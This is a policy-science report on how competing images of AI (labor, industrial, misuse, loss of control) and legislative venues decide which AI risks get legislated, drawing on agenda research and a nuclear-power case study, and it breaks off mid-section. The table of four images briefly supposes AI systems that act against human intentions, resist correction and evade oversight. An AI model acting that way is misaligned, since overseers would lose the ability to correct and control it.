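# How competing policy images of AI decide which risks get legislated

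## What policy images and venues are

Agenda research, a branch of political science, studies why governments act on some problems and not others. Applied to artificial intelligence, it examines which of AI's dangers and promises end up in law, and whether a dominant policy image of AI, such as a threat to jobs or an industry to win with, keeps legislators from acting on its catastrophic risks. On 16 September 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the electricity that AI data centers use, according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers on energy costs* (2026). That same week, more than 100 Democrats were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session until Congress advanced meaningful safeguards on AI. The bill does not include any such safeguards, as Gold (2026) noted in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data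 Center Electricity Costs*.

### Agendas, images and tone

An agenda is the set of problems to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. The political scientist John Kingdon distinguished this governmental agenda from the decision agenda, a shorter list of problems awaiting an active decision, as Cairney (2011) explains in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*. Smoking was on the governmental agenda of the United States in 1964, when a House committee held five days of hearings on it, and reached the decision agenda in 1965, when Congress voted on a law requiring warning labels. Scholars of public policy use "agenda setting" to mean how an issue gets a government's attention. *Comparative Studies of Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson 2011) notes that communications scholars use the phrase for the influence of news coverage on what the public thinks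 about, while students of parliaments often use it for leaders' control over the order of votes.

A policy image is the way people publicly understand an issue. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, define it as "a mixture of empirical information and emotive appeals". Tobacco has had several. U.S. farm programs of the 1930s treated it as a crop, with price supports and acreage allotments for growers, and after the Second World War the government shipped cigarettes abroad as foreign aid, as *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* recounts. In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that cigarette smoking is a health hazard. Tobacco did support farmers and did kill smokers, and people who argue over an image often emphasize different facts instead of disputing the other side's. Cairney observes that governments restrict smoking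 when they see it as a health matter and support the industry when they see it as an economic one.

Tone is the favorable or unfavorable slant of an image, and it can change while the subject stays the same. An article that celebrates the earnings from cigarette exports and one that deplores selling cigarettes to poor countries both treat tobacco as a trade good, but with opposite tones. *How to evaluate it*, a study of news coverage, found that an issue's prominence in the news and the tone of its coverage both affect how important the public thinks it is. A researcher who counts only how often newspapers mention an issue therefore misses the effect of tone.

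### Venues, monopolies and punctuations

A venue is an institution with the authority to decide on an issue, such as a government department, a legislative committee, a court, a state, or an international body. Few issues naturally belong to one venue. For tobacco, the Agriculture Department ran the price supports, the Federal Trade Commission regulated cigarette advertising, and courts heard the lawsuits.

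Venue shopping means taking an issue to an institution more likely to accept one's image of it. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give the example of Mississippi's attorney general, whose novel legal theories were behind most of the action that led to the American tobacco settlement. The state sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states copied the idea, and the industry ended up paying hundreds of billions of dollars and giving up billboard advertising. Senators from tobacco states could hold up a bill in Washington, but they had no say in a Mississippi court. However, Cairney notes that groups often find a sympathetic venue by trial and error.

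A policy monopoly exists when a closed group of officials and interests controls an issue and a favorable image protects that control. Tobacco policy was a monopoly for decades. Members of Congress from tobacco-growing states sat on or chaired the important committees, and together with the Agriculture Department, the farmers and the cigarette companies they formed what political scientists call an iron triangle. People inside a monopoly can keep others out by describing the issue as technical, as dull, or as a problem that earlier policy has largely solved and that now needs only administration.

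A punctuation is a burst of large policy change after a long period of small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the term from evolutionary biology. In the United States, for example, the federal government played a modest part in criminal justice until the late 1960s. Congress then passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

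No fixed size separates a punctuation from an ordinary change, so researchers look at the whole distribution of changes. Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly percentage changes in sixty categories of US federal spending from fiscal year 1947 to 2003. If governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances, those changes should form a bell curve. Compared with a bell curve, the actual distribution had more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and many more very large ones. This is good evidence that bursts are a regular feature of American budgets, but weaker evidence about regulation, which has no dollar figure to track from year to year.

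### How image and venue act on each other

The older half of the theory comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), which treats politics as a struggle over how many people get involved in a fight. The winning side in a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the losing side gains by drawing in bystanders, who may change the balance. The reference entry *E. E. Schattschneider* calls these two efforts the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues. Conflict spreads easily once outsiders notice it, and the study guide *Schattschneider Reading Questions* quotes the book's phrase for this, the "tremendous contagiousness" of conflict.

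Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones turned this into a theory of policy change in a 1991 article and a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. For the book, they tracked nine issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, through congressional hearings and an index of magazine articles (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, *Studying Policy Dynamics*, 2000). They extended Schattschneider's argument by treating the branches and levels of government as places where a losing side can recruit bystanders. Instead of rousing the general public, an excluded group can sometimes take a fairly technical argument to a committee or court that would see the matter differently.

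Changes in image and changes in venue can reinforce each other. Suppose a monopoly controls an issue under one image and its opponents promote another. Officials who had stayed away now see a reason to act, because the new image places the issue within their own work. Their hearings, rules and court cases then bring that image to more people, some of whom have authority of their own. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) wrote in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* that venue change can bring dramatic reversals in policy. They used the term "subsystem collapse" for the point at which interests unfriendly to an industry can intrude on its policymaking in critical ways.

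American environmental policy shows how policy images and venues can reinforce each other over time. Environmental groups that kept losing before a federal regulator appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. Congress adopted the groups' image of the issue and passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969. The act opened two more venues to the groups by giving them easier access to the courts and preparing the way for the Environmental Protection Agency.

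The loop can stall, as it did with tobacco in 1964. In June, five months after the Surgeon General's committee reported, the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule requiring a health warning on every cigarette pack. The commission had no part in the farm programs, but the health image gave it a reason to step in, and its rule would have spread that image to every smoker. Within days the House commerce committee opened hearings and asked the commission to hold off until Congress had studied the subject. The commission agreed. The health image had given more officials a claim on tobacco policy without settling which of them would prevail.

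Venues also shape policy images. Each institution has its own language, regular participants and limits, and officials responsible for farm income mostly hear from people who care about farm income. An issue that is taken up early in one venue can keep the corresponding image for a long time. Enthusiasm often determines which venue takes up an issue first. Cairney distinguishes two kinds of mobilization. One is a wave of public optimism, after which governments back a new technology and leave the details to experts. The other is a wave of criticism, in which excluded groups attack the resulting arrangement. Civilian nuclear power in the United States went through both.

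The loop has limits as an explanation. An issue must reach the agenda before a punctuation can happen, but reaching it doesn't guarantee one, because opponents often weaken reform when the decision is made. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In the crime case, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together, and Baumgartner and colleagues decline to name any of them as the primary cause. A study that finds a new image alongside a new law therefore hasn't shown that the image caused the law.

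### Four images of AI

Most arguments for legislating on AI, or for declining to, draw on one of four images.

| Image | AI seen as | Sample purpose of a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | A matter of jobs, wages, skills and control at work | Make large employers report the layoffs they attribute to AI |
| Industrial | A matter of growth, investment and competition between countries | Speed up permits for data centers |
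| Misuse | A tool for deliberate serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons | Make developers test, before release, whether a model helps people build biological weapons |
| Loss of control | A system that may act against human intentions and resist correction | Make developers test whether a model evades oversight, and keep the means to shut it down |

The claim drawn from agenda research is that the labor and industrial images crowd out the misuse and loss-of-control images in legislatures. People often group misuse and loss of control as "catastrophic risk", and a single bill can address both, usually by setting duties for the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. But the two risks call for different remedies. Requiring an AI company to screen its customers may stop a terrorist but does nothing about a model that disobeys the company. A legislature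 could therefore act vigorously on misuse without addressing loss of control.

An image is also different from a position. The labor image has a hopeful tone in a speech about new skills and a fearful one in a speech about layoffs. The industrial image usually has a favorable tone, but a legislator who worries that a rival country will dominate AI also uses it.

Other images of AI outside these four also produce bills. One is child protection, which centers on chatbots that befriend or harm minors. Another is deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures, audio or video of real people. A third is household energy costs, the image behind the data-center bill. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about what data centers do to energy prices. These images make the crowding-out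 claim harder to test. If bills on children or electricity advance while bills on catastrophic risk stall, something other than worry about jobs or enthusiasm for industry may be crowding out the stalled bills.

A single bill can also combine images. The data-center bill's Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado, defended it on behalf of families paying their electric bills and also warned that without more power the country could come to depend on China for its digital infrastructure. The Policy Agendas Project, the large database that grew out of the 1993 book, assigns each hearing and each law a single code for its predominant topic, so its counts omit a bill's secondary image.

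### How an American bill becomes law

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees according to its subject. This gives sponsors a reason to word bills carefully, because a bill about AI and wages goes to different committees than a bill about AI and export controls. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills die in committee, generally without anyone voting against them.

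Once a bill leaves committee, it needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders largely control in the House. A simple majority there is enough to pass most bills. Passage is harder in the Senate, where a minority can keep debate open and closing debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of the 100 votes. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought even the data-center bill, which had three opponents in the House, was unlikely to clear the Senate before the November midterm elections. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, as the present one does on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again.

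Leaders can get around some of these obstacles by folding a stalled bill into an omnibus, a large package that joins many measures in a single vote. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner and colleagues record this as a separate outcome, alongside passage by one chamber, a veto and a signature. A search only for AI bills that became law under their own names will miss provisions enacted this way.

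Researchers' findings also depend on which stage of policymaking they study. In the United States, new issues tend to appear first in presidential speeches, bill introductions and hearings, and Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson report that these early stages reflect the public's priorities better than laws and budgets do. Counting hearings can therefore give a different answer from counting statutes about which AI risks legislators take seriously. When a bill fails in Congress, its supporters can pursue the same goal in a state legislature, an agency or a court, and may do better there.

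## How limited attention could let one image push out another

One image of AI can crowd out another only if the two compete for something scarce. Agenda researchers think the scarce thing is attention, meaning the time and concentration that legislators, their staff and their leaders can give to a subject. Some parts of a legislature run short of attention much sooner than others.

### Many issues in committee, few on the floor

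Herbert Simon, an American scholar of how organizations make decisions, noticed that a person can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, whereas an organization can divide its work and attend to many. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner and colleagues apply this to American government. Committees, together with the agencies and interest groups around them, handle thousands of issues in parallel, with specialists bargaining over small adjustments. One committee can discuss crop insurance while another discusses fighter jets. Congress as a whole and the president handle issues serially, a few prominent ones at a time.

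The labor and loss-of-control images of AI therefore need not compete in committee. A labor committee can question employers about layoffs on the same morning that a science committee questions engineers about models that evade oversight. But a layoff-reporting bill and a frontier-model testing bill may compete for floor time in the same crowded week. If scarce attention lets one image crowd out another, the effect should be mild in counts of hearings and severe in counts of floor votes.

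Within a single issue, too, people tend to focus on one side of a policy at a time, though most policies have several. Bryan Jones called an abrupt change of focus a "serial shift". Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a policy that promotes economic growth but harms human rights. If decision makers start to focus on the harm, they may reverse their choice without changing their values. Likewise, a legislator who worries about both unemployment and uncontrollable AI might vote differently on the same bill depending on which worry the debate had made more prominent. This part of the theory bears most directly on competition between images, since the rest mainly describes competition between whole issues, such as health and defense.

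### Why legislatures ignore a problem and then rush at it

Friction is the set of costs that an issue must overcome to become law, such as votes, vetoes and scarce floor time. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, add two costs that arise before anyone votes: finding out about a problem, and noticing that there is something to find out. They put the idea in a pair of equations. In an institution without costs,

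R = βS

where S is the strength of the signal that a problem gives off, R is the change in policy, and β is the benefit of acting on the signal, a number below one. With costs C, this becomes

R = βS − C

and the institution does nothing until βS exceeds C. Suppose β is 0.5 and C is 10. A signal of 16 gets no response, because 8 doesn't cover the cost, while a signal of 30 gets a response of 5.

The second equation explains neglect but not the rush that follows it, because subtracting a cost can only make a response smaller. Jones and colleagues compare the rush to an earthquake. Friction holds two tectonic plates in place while pressure builds between them, so when they slip, they slip a long way. Another explanation is a cascade, in which politicians who see their colleagues taking up an issue hurry to join them and soon react more to one another than to the problem.

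Social Security, the American public pension program, changed little in the 1940s and then expanded sharply. After amending the program in 1939, Congress made only two minor adjustments in a decade, though Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 Social Security bills in 1941 alone. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77 percent and extended coverage to a much larger share of the population. Inflation-adjusted spending on the program grew 3 percent in the fiscal year before the reform, then 25 and 37 percent in the two years after it.

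Friction alone is therefore a rival explanation to crowding out. Catastrophic AI risk could stay out of law for years because the signal about it was still too weak to overcome that friction, however much or little legislators talked about jobs.

### The evidence for friction

No one can measure most of the signals that reach a government, so researchers infer friction from how its responses are distributed. Governments receive information from many sources, and if those sources are largely independent, the central limit theorem implies that their combined changes will follow a bell curve. Researchers therefore treat a bell curve as a sign of proportionate response, and a pattern like that of federal spending, which has more tiny changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would, as a sign of friction.

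Kurtosis measures how far a distribution has this peaked and fat-tailed shape. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 of 100 programs keep the same budget, one gains 10 percent and one loses 10 percent, the variance is 2, the average fourth power is 200, and the kurtosis is 200 divided by 4, or 50. Fourth powers give outliers so much weight that a few unusual years can change the result greatly. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure that is less sensitive to outliers and equals about 0.123 for a bell curve.

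Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for American elections, stock prices, news coverage, hearings, laws and budgets. For the policy series, they used yearly changes in how much of each activity fell under each of nineteen topics. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) did the same for 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, and also calculated L-kurtosis. The American figures from the two studies are below.

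| American series | Kurtosis (2003 study) | L-kurtosis (2009 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 3 | 0.123 |
| House elections | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 | 0.28 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 0.33 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 | 0.27 |
| Statutes | 23.81 | 0.25 |
| Budget authority | 85.29 | 0.48 |
| Budget outlays | 59.55 | 0.54 |

All 32 series in the 2009 study have a higher peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, and budgets score far higher than everything else in all three countries (0.64 in Belgium). Jones and colleagues report averages of 6.37 for elections, markets and news, 22.84 for hearings, laws and other policy processes, and 72.42 for budgets. Friction would produce this order, since a budget has to go through more people than a newspaper story does.

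The evidence is weaker for the comparison that matters most for AI bills, between hearings and statutes. Passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing, so the theory predicts higher scores for statutes, but they score lower than hearings on both measures. When Jones and colleagues fit a curve to the large increases alone, statutes have the longest tail of any policy series except budgets, followed by executive orders, House hearings, Senate hearings and newspaper stories, as the theory expects. L-kurtosis, a steadier measure, gives less support. The published American values average about 0.26 both for elections and news and for hearings, bills and laws, though in Denmark and Belgium the parliamentary series score somewhat higher than elections and news. Friction looks well established for spending, but for regulation the case for it rests more on common sense about vetoes and floor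 time than on these numbers.

Jones and colleagues also warn that cascades and friction produce the same fat tails, so the shape of a distribution can't show which one caused it. They find that governments enter new areas abruptly and leave old ones gradually, so an image of AI that gets into law early may keep its agencies and budgets long after attention has moved on.

### What news storms do to hearings

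Studies of this kind infer an uneven response without measuring the signal. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) measured one signal, front-page coverage in the *New York Times*, and compared it with congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. They sorted 31,034 stories and 15,435 hearings by topic and month and kept the sixteen domestic topics. They defined a "media storm" as coverage that rose by at least 150 percent over the previous week, filled at least a fifth of the front page and lasted a week or more. They found sixty-one domestic storms, including coverage of Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting.

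Congress reacted more strongly to each additional story after recent media storms. With no storm in the previous three months, an extra percentage point of front-page attention to a topic went with an extra 0.26 points in its share of hearings. Each of those months with a storm added 0.13 points to this effect, so it doubled after two such months. In separate estimates for storm and non-storm periods, the effects were 0.68 and 0.20 points, although the difference was only marginally significant.

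The equation also subtracts 2.4 points for each storm month, so a storm predicts more hearings than the same amount of calm coverage only when a topic has averaged more than about 18 percent of the front page over three months. The typical topic averaged 3 percent, so the study supports the idea of a threshold, but one that few topics reach. The model explains about 5 percent of the variation within topics over time. Hearings also helped predict coverage, though less strongly than coverage predicted hearings.

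Suppose a wave of layoffs that employers blamed on AI set off a media storm. Congress would hold more labor hearings. Walgrave and colleagues expect a storm on one topic to leave less room for others, but they did not test this. They measured each topic's hearings as a share of all hearings, so a rise in one topic's share must lower the combined share of the others. Whether the number of other hearings also falls depends on whether Congress can hold more hearings in total.

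### Is the agenda a fixed size?

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk made the classic case that public attention is scarce. In their model, each arena where people discuss problems has a finite "carrying capacity", and problems and their promoters compete to get in and stay in.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, concluded, more strictly, that agenda setting is a zero-sum game, in which any new issue gets on the agenda at the expense of another. Zhu listed several limits on attention. A network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* held about eight. Survey respondents who could name as many important problems as they liked named four or five on average. Policymakers have the same mental limits as everyone else and more issues competing for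 their time.

Zhu turned the idea into an equation for the change in public concern about an issue from one week to the next:

change in P = b × (M × Q) − c × (N × P)

P is the percentage of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name a competing one. M is news coverage of the issue, N is coverage of its competitor, and b and c measure how strongly each kind of coverage draws people to its issue. With several competitors, one adds up the terms. The term with b represents people whom coverage draws to the issue from a competing one, and the term with c represents people who leave it for a competitor. Nobody becomes newly concerned in the model, so one issue can gain people only when another loses them.

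Zhu tested whether issues compete for public attention, using the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. Some issues competed with each other, while in other cases only one issue drew attention from the other. An earlier version of the model suggested that studies of a single issue had overstated the effect of its coverage by 30 to 78 percent. One weakness of the test is that the polls asked for the single most important problem, which builds some of the competition into the data. Zhu also had to estimate the weeks between only sixteen polls. A longer study by Zhu and Winson Peng points the same way. It compared competition, cooperation and coexistence between issues over some sixty years of the American public agenda, and competition prevailed, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from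 their research centre in Hong Kong.

This evidence is all about the public, and legislatures have more room to expand their attention because they can hold more hearings, hire staff and create subcommittees. Baumgartner and colleagues concede in the 2009 study that the size of a government's agenda is not absolutely fixed. They calculated their main results assuming that it is, then repeated the calculation without that assumption and found a similar pattern. In *Comparative Studies of Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner and colleagues also note that peace and a sound economy leave more space for new issues. Attention to one problem can also make it easier to get a hearing for a related one, as happened in the United States with issues that people could connect to the war on terror. Similarly, in Hilgartner and Bosk's model, links between arenas help problems grow.

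The two sides disagree less about AI than they seem to, because a limit on Congress's total attention doesn't fix how much of it goes to AI. Even if Congress had exactly a thousand hours a year to spend, worry about AI and jobs could take hours away from highways and leave the hours spent on catastrophic AI risk unchanged, or add to them. The crowding-out claim requires attention to be zero-sum within AI, which doesn't follow from a zero-sum agenda overall.

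### Share and amount

A simple identity keeps the two ideas apart:

attention to a risk = its share of AI attention × total AI attention

In a hypothetical parliament, members give 200 speeches about AI in one year, and 40 of them (20 percent) are mainly about loss of control. The next year, amid a wave of layoffs, they give 1,000 speeches about AI, and 80 of them (8 percent) are mainly about loss of control. The number of speeches about loss of control has doubled because the total grew fivefold while the share shrank by a factor of two and a half. Attention to a risk rises whenever total attention to AI grows by a larger factor than the risk's share shrinks.

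Crowding out may have occurred despite the larger number of speeches. If members would have given 120 speeches on loss of control in a year without layoffs, the layoffs displaced 40. If they would have given only 50, the layoffs added 30. A researcher studying real parliamentary speeches also needs to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### Three forms of crowding out, and the opposite

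Attention displacement is the form of crowding out in which more attention to one image leaves less for another. It is the form closest to the theory of scarce attention. A researcher could test for it by finding an outside event that raised attention to jobs or foreign competition but had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a factory closure or a trade dispute. If displacement occurred, the legislators most affected by the event should afterwards hold fewer hearings and make fewer speeches on catastrophic risk than comparable colleagues. If they do not, the hypothesis fails for that event. A smaller share of attention for catastrophic risk would not be enough to support the hypothesis, as the invented parliament shows.

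Jurisdiction capture occurs when an image sends the issue to a venue that ignores other risks. Suppose legislators come to see AI mainly as a workforce matter, and chamber officials refer most AI bills to the labor committee. Its members know about wages and training and mostly hear from unions and employers. Loss of control could disappear from the bills even as total attention to AI rose sharply. Good evidence would be a pair of bills with similar testing duties, one presented as workforce policy and the other as national security, that went to different committees and came out with different duties. The hypothesis would be weaker if labor and commerce committees regularly added testing duties, or if other committees kept writing frontier-model bills at the same rate. Committees work in parallel, so one can capture an issue only if the others leave it alone.

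In vehicle substitution, passing one AI bill uses up the demand or the floor time for another. Leaders may feel that they have dealt with AI this session, and voters may agree. If so, new cosponsors, scheduled votes or public demand for the remaining AI bills would drop soon after one passed, compared with similar bills in a chamber that had passed nothing. If the remaining bills advanced as fast as before or faster, substitution would be the wrong explanation. A bill can also use up demand or floor time without using up the other. In the week that the House passed its data-center bill, more than 100 Democrats were still asking for AI safeguards, so the bill had not used up demand among them, though it may still have used up floor time.

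In bundling, the opposite of crowding out, attention to one risk helps get another legislated. A hearing on AI and jobs may include a witness who warns about loss of control, and sponsors of a popular worker-protection bill may add a section on testing frontier models to win a few more votes. If bundling occurs, then as attention to labor or industry grows, more catastrophic-risk provisions should appear in bills on those subjects and survive to the final text. If such provisions stay rare, or if members routinely strip them out before passage, there is little bundling. Databases that code each hearing or law only by its main topic will miss bundling and make crowding out look larger than it is.

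Several of these effects can occur together. Labor hearings might introduce more members to the issue of catastrophic risk while a labor bill takes the only floor slot that spring. A researcher would then find bundling by counting hearings but substitution by counting laws.

### Other reasons a bill might stall

A stalled frontier-model bill is weak evidence for any form of crowding out, because most bills stall. Frontier-model bills should be compared with non-AI bills that are equally contentious and equally costly to business. If both kinds stall at the same rate, the usual difficulty of passing a bill is enough to explain the result.

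A change in party control can look like one image pushing out another. A new majority brings new committee chairs with their own favorite subjects, so an election might increase hearings on labor and reduce hearings on catastrophic risk without either change causing the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing months within a single majority's term. Elections don't explain every shift in priorities, though. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study by Peter John and Will Jennings of the Queen's speech, the British government's annual statement of its plans. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities it set out came in the first year of a new government.

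A veto threat can produce what looks like vehicle substitution. Leaders who expect the president to veto a testing bill have little reason to spend floor time on it, and they may pass an easier AI bill instead. The easier bill then seems to have displaced the testing bill, which would have stalled even if the calendar were empty. American states offer a partial check, because their governors disagree about AI and their legislatures consider similar bills. Real substitution should appear even where the governor would sign both bills.

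Lobbying is the hardest influence to separate from the effect of a policy image. An AI company that opposes testing duties has reason to emphasize growth and competition with China while also lobbying the members who will vote. Lawmakers would then hear more of the industrial image and reject the testing bill, and the company's money might explain both. The image could have little effect on the vote even if the company's executives sincerely believed what they said. Better evidence would come from a case in which an outside event, such as an accident or a rival country's breakthrough, suddenly changed the prevailing image while the same lobbyists kept opposing the same bill. If support for the bill moved with the image, lobbying alone could not explain the change.

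## Evidence from nuclear power: how a safety image replaced an economic one

Civilian nuclear power is the case Baumgartner and Jones developed most fully, first in their 1991 article and then in a chapter of their 1993 book. For about twenty years, American officials treated it as a source of cheap energy and national prestige, although they knew that a reactor accident could kill thousands of people. Then danger became the dominant image. According to *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), an outline of the book, Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous.

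### One committee and one agency

Congress created the nuclear monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the technology under a new Atomic Energy Commission. The act also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. Unlike most joint committees, which only study a subject, this one could write bills and send them to the floor of both chambers, and every atomic energy bill went to it. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a chapter from a critical history of the industry, blames the arrangement for blurring the line between legislative and executive authority. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, which left the commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry.

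The committee's membership was stable. Chet Holifield of California joined at the start and was still on the list it printed in August 1974 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974).

A favorable image protected the arrangement. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010; first edition 1993), Jones and Baumgartner argue that such images work best when they appeal to a value no politician will contest, such as progress or economic growth. Outsiders who accept the image either approve or lose interest, so nobody has to exclude them. In the 1950s, a member of Congress from a farm district had no reason to ask how a reactor's cooling system worked.

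### How Baumgartner and Jones measured the change

Baumgartner and Jones measured nuclear power's image using the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an annual index of articles in general-interest American magazines. They listed the articles on civilian nuclear power and had coders judge each one by its title alone. A title counted as favorable if it would please someone in the industry, unfavorable if it would displease them, and neutral otherwise. For example, an article on the first town to run on atomic power would be favorable, and one on leaking waste would be unfavorable.

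For Congress, they used published abstracts of hearings. These show which committee or subcommittee held each hearing and whether the hearing dealt with developing the industry or with its hazards and failures. They measured venue by counting the committees. They compared both series with records of regulation, stock prices and the state of the industry.

Magazine coverage surged in the mid-1950s, and most titles were favorable or neutral. Unfavorable titles began to outnumber favorable ones at the end of the 1960s and continued to do so. In Congress, the joint committee held nearly all the hearings until the late 1960s and mostly discussed how to help the industry grow. Hearings multiplied during the 1970s, with many other committees holding them, and most of the new ones were critical.

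Much of the change in Congress came from new participants. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed several issues through committee hearings and found that particular committees lean consistently to one side, and that new committees often claim an issue once people redefine it. A committee didn't need authority over nuclear bills to get involved, because any committee can hold a fact-finding hearing on a subject related to its work.

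People inside the field changed their minds much less. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, a report on a 1983 survey, says that hearings had become more numerous and sharper in tone. Yet most of the regulators, congressional leaders, outside experts and financiers surveyed still supported nuclear energy. This fits Jones and Baumgartner's argument that challengers don't need to persuade their opponents if they can bring in officials who see the issue differently.

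Titles are a rough measure of an image, since a reassuring article can have an alarming title. The index also changed. Baumgartner and colleagues later warned that publishers of indexes such as the *Readers' Guide* add headings when a subject becomes important, so a rising count of titles may partly reflect the added headings. This problem affects the balance between favorable and unfavorable titles less than the count, though a new heading on reactor accidents would add mostly unfavorable titles.

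Newer data weaken part of the original study's account, because some of the spread of nuclear hearings to new venues was probably part of a general expansion in Congress. Baumgartner and Jones showed in *The Politics of Information* (2015) that Congress took up a much wider range of subjects between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, while its committees divided into more subcommittees and many issues gained new venues. The original study counted nuclear power hearings without a full count of Congress's other activity. *Congressional Hearings* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) now records all hearings since 1946, so researchers can calculate nuclear power's share.

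The newer data may also miss some of the hearings that helped break the monopoly, such as those on warm water from reactors. Coders give each hearing a single main topic, so these hearings could be counted as water pollution and left out of the nuclear series.

### Which changed first

The main changes came within about ten years.

| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | A Senate pollution subcommittee holds hearings on warm water discharged by power plants | Venue |
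| 1968–1970 | Unfavorable magazine titles overtake favorable ones | Image |
| 1969 | Congress passes the National Environmental Policy Act | Policy |
| 1971 | A federal appeals court orders the commission to apply the act fully | Venue |
| 1973 | Reactor orders peak | Industry |
| 1974 | Congress votes to abolish the commission and separate regulation from promotion | Policy |
| 1976 | California stops approving new plants until there is a way to dispose of their waste | Venue and policy |
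| 1977 | Congress abolishes the joint committee | Venue |
| 1979 | A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melts down | Accident |

The policy image of nuclear power and the institutions that controlled it changed at almost the same time, and large changes in nuclear policy followed. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy near the end of this process, after the committee had lost most of its control. Its jurisdiction passed to several committees in each chamber, including ones responsible for the environment. The Three Mile Island accident, which many people remember as the turning point, happened after all of these changes.

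The dispute over warm water from power plants shows how a new image of nuclear power opened a new venue for regulating it. Power plants release heated water, which can harm fish. The Atomic Energy Commission maintained that it had legal authority only over radiation, and a federal appeals court agreed in January 1969. But Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution had a clear claim to the subject and had already held hearings on it. In 1970, Congress passed a water-quality law that required companies to obtain a state's certification before they could get a federal license, including a reactor license.

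The court cases show that opponents needed a law they could use as well as a venue. In 1956 the commission approved an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said there was too little information to be sure it would be safe. The United Automobile Workers and other unions objected before the commission and went to court in 1959, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Opponents lost again in the warm-water case. They won in 1971, when the appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission had not complied with the National Environmental Policy Act when it licensed the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The safety image was stronger by then, but the judges also had a statute that had not existed in 1961.

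The unions' challenge is also an early case of organized labor warning of a catastrophic risk. The unions feared for members who lived near the reactor, and they took the safety argument to court about ten years before magazine coverage turned negative.

States became involved through ballot measures and legislation. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* describes a movement in which some activists worked within existing institutions, putting proposed halts to construction on state ballots and intervening in federal licensing hearings, while others used nonviolent direct action at the plants. The ballot campaigns mostly failed. California's voters rejected one measure by about two to one in June 1976, and voters in six more states rejected similar measures that November. Days before the June vote, however, California's legislature had passed the waste law, which is still in force,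 partly as a milder alternative to the ballot measure.

Federal law let states defend nuclear laws in court with an economic image but not a safety one. Minnesota tried to hold a reactor to stricter radiation limits than the commission's, and federal courts struck the limits down because federal law preempts, or overrides, state law on the same subject. The safety image had helped to motivate California's law, but the state defended it as economic policy when utilities challenged it. The state argued that customers could end up paying for plants that had to close because they had nowhere to put their waste. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted the argument and left the law in place.

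### The frame of a runaway technology

Favorable and unfavorable are crude categories, because people can object to a technology for different reasons. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani distinguished these reasons in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They studied television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from the years between 1945 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and sorted this material into "packages", each with a central idea and its own slogans and metaphors.

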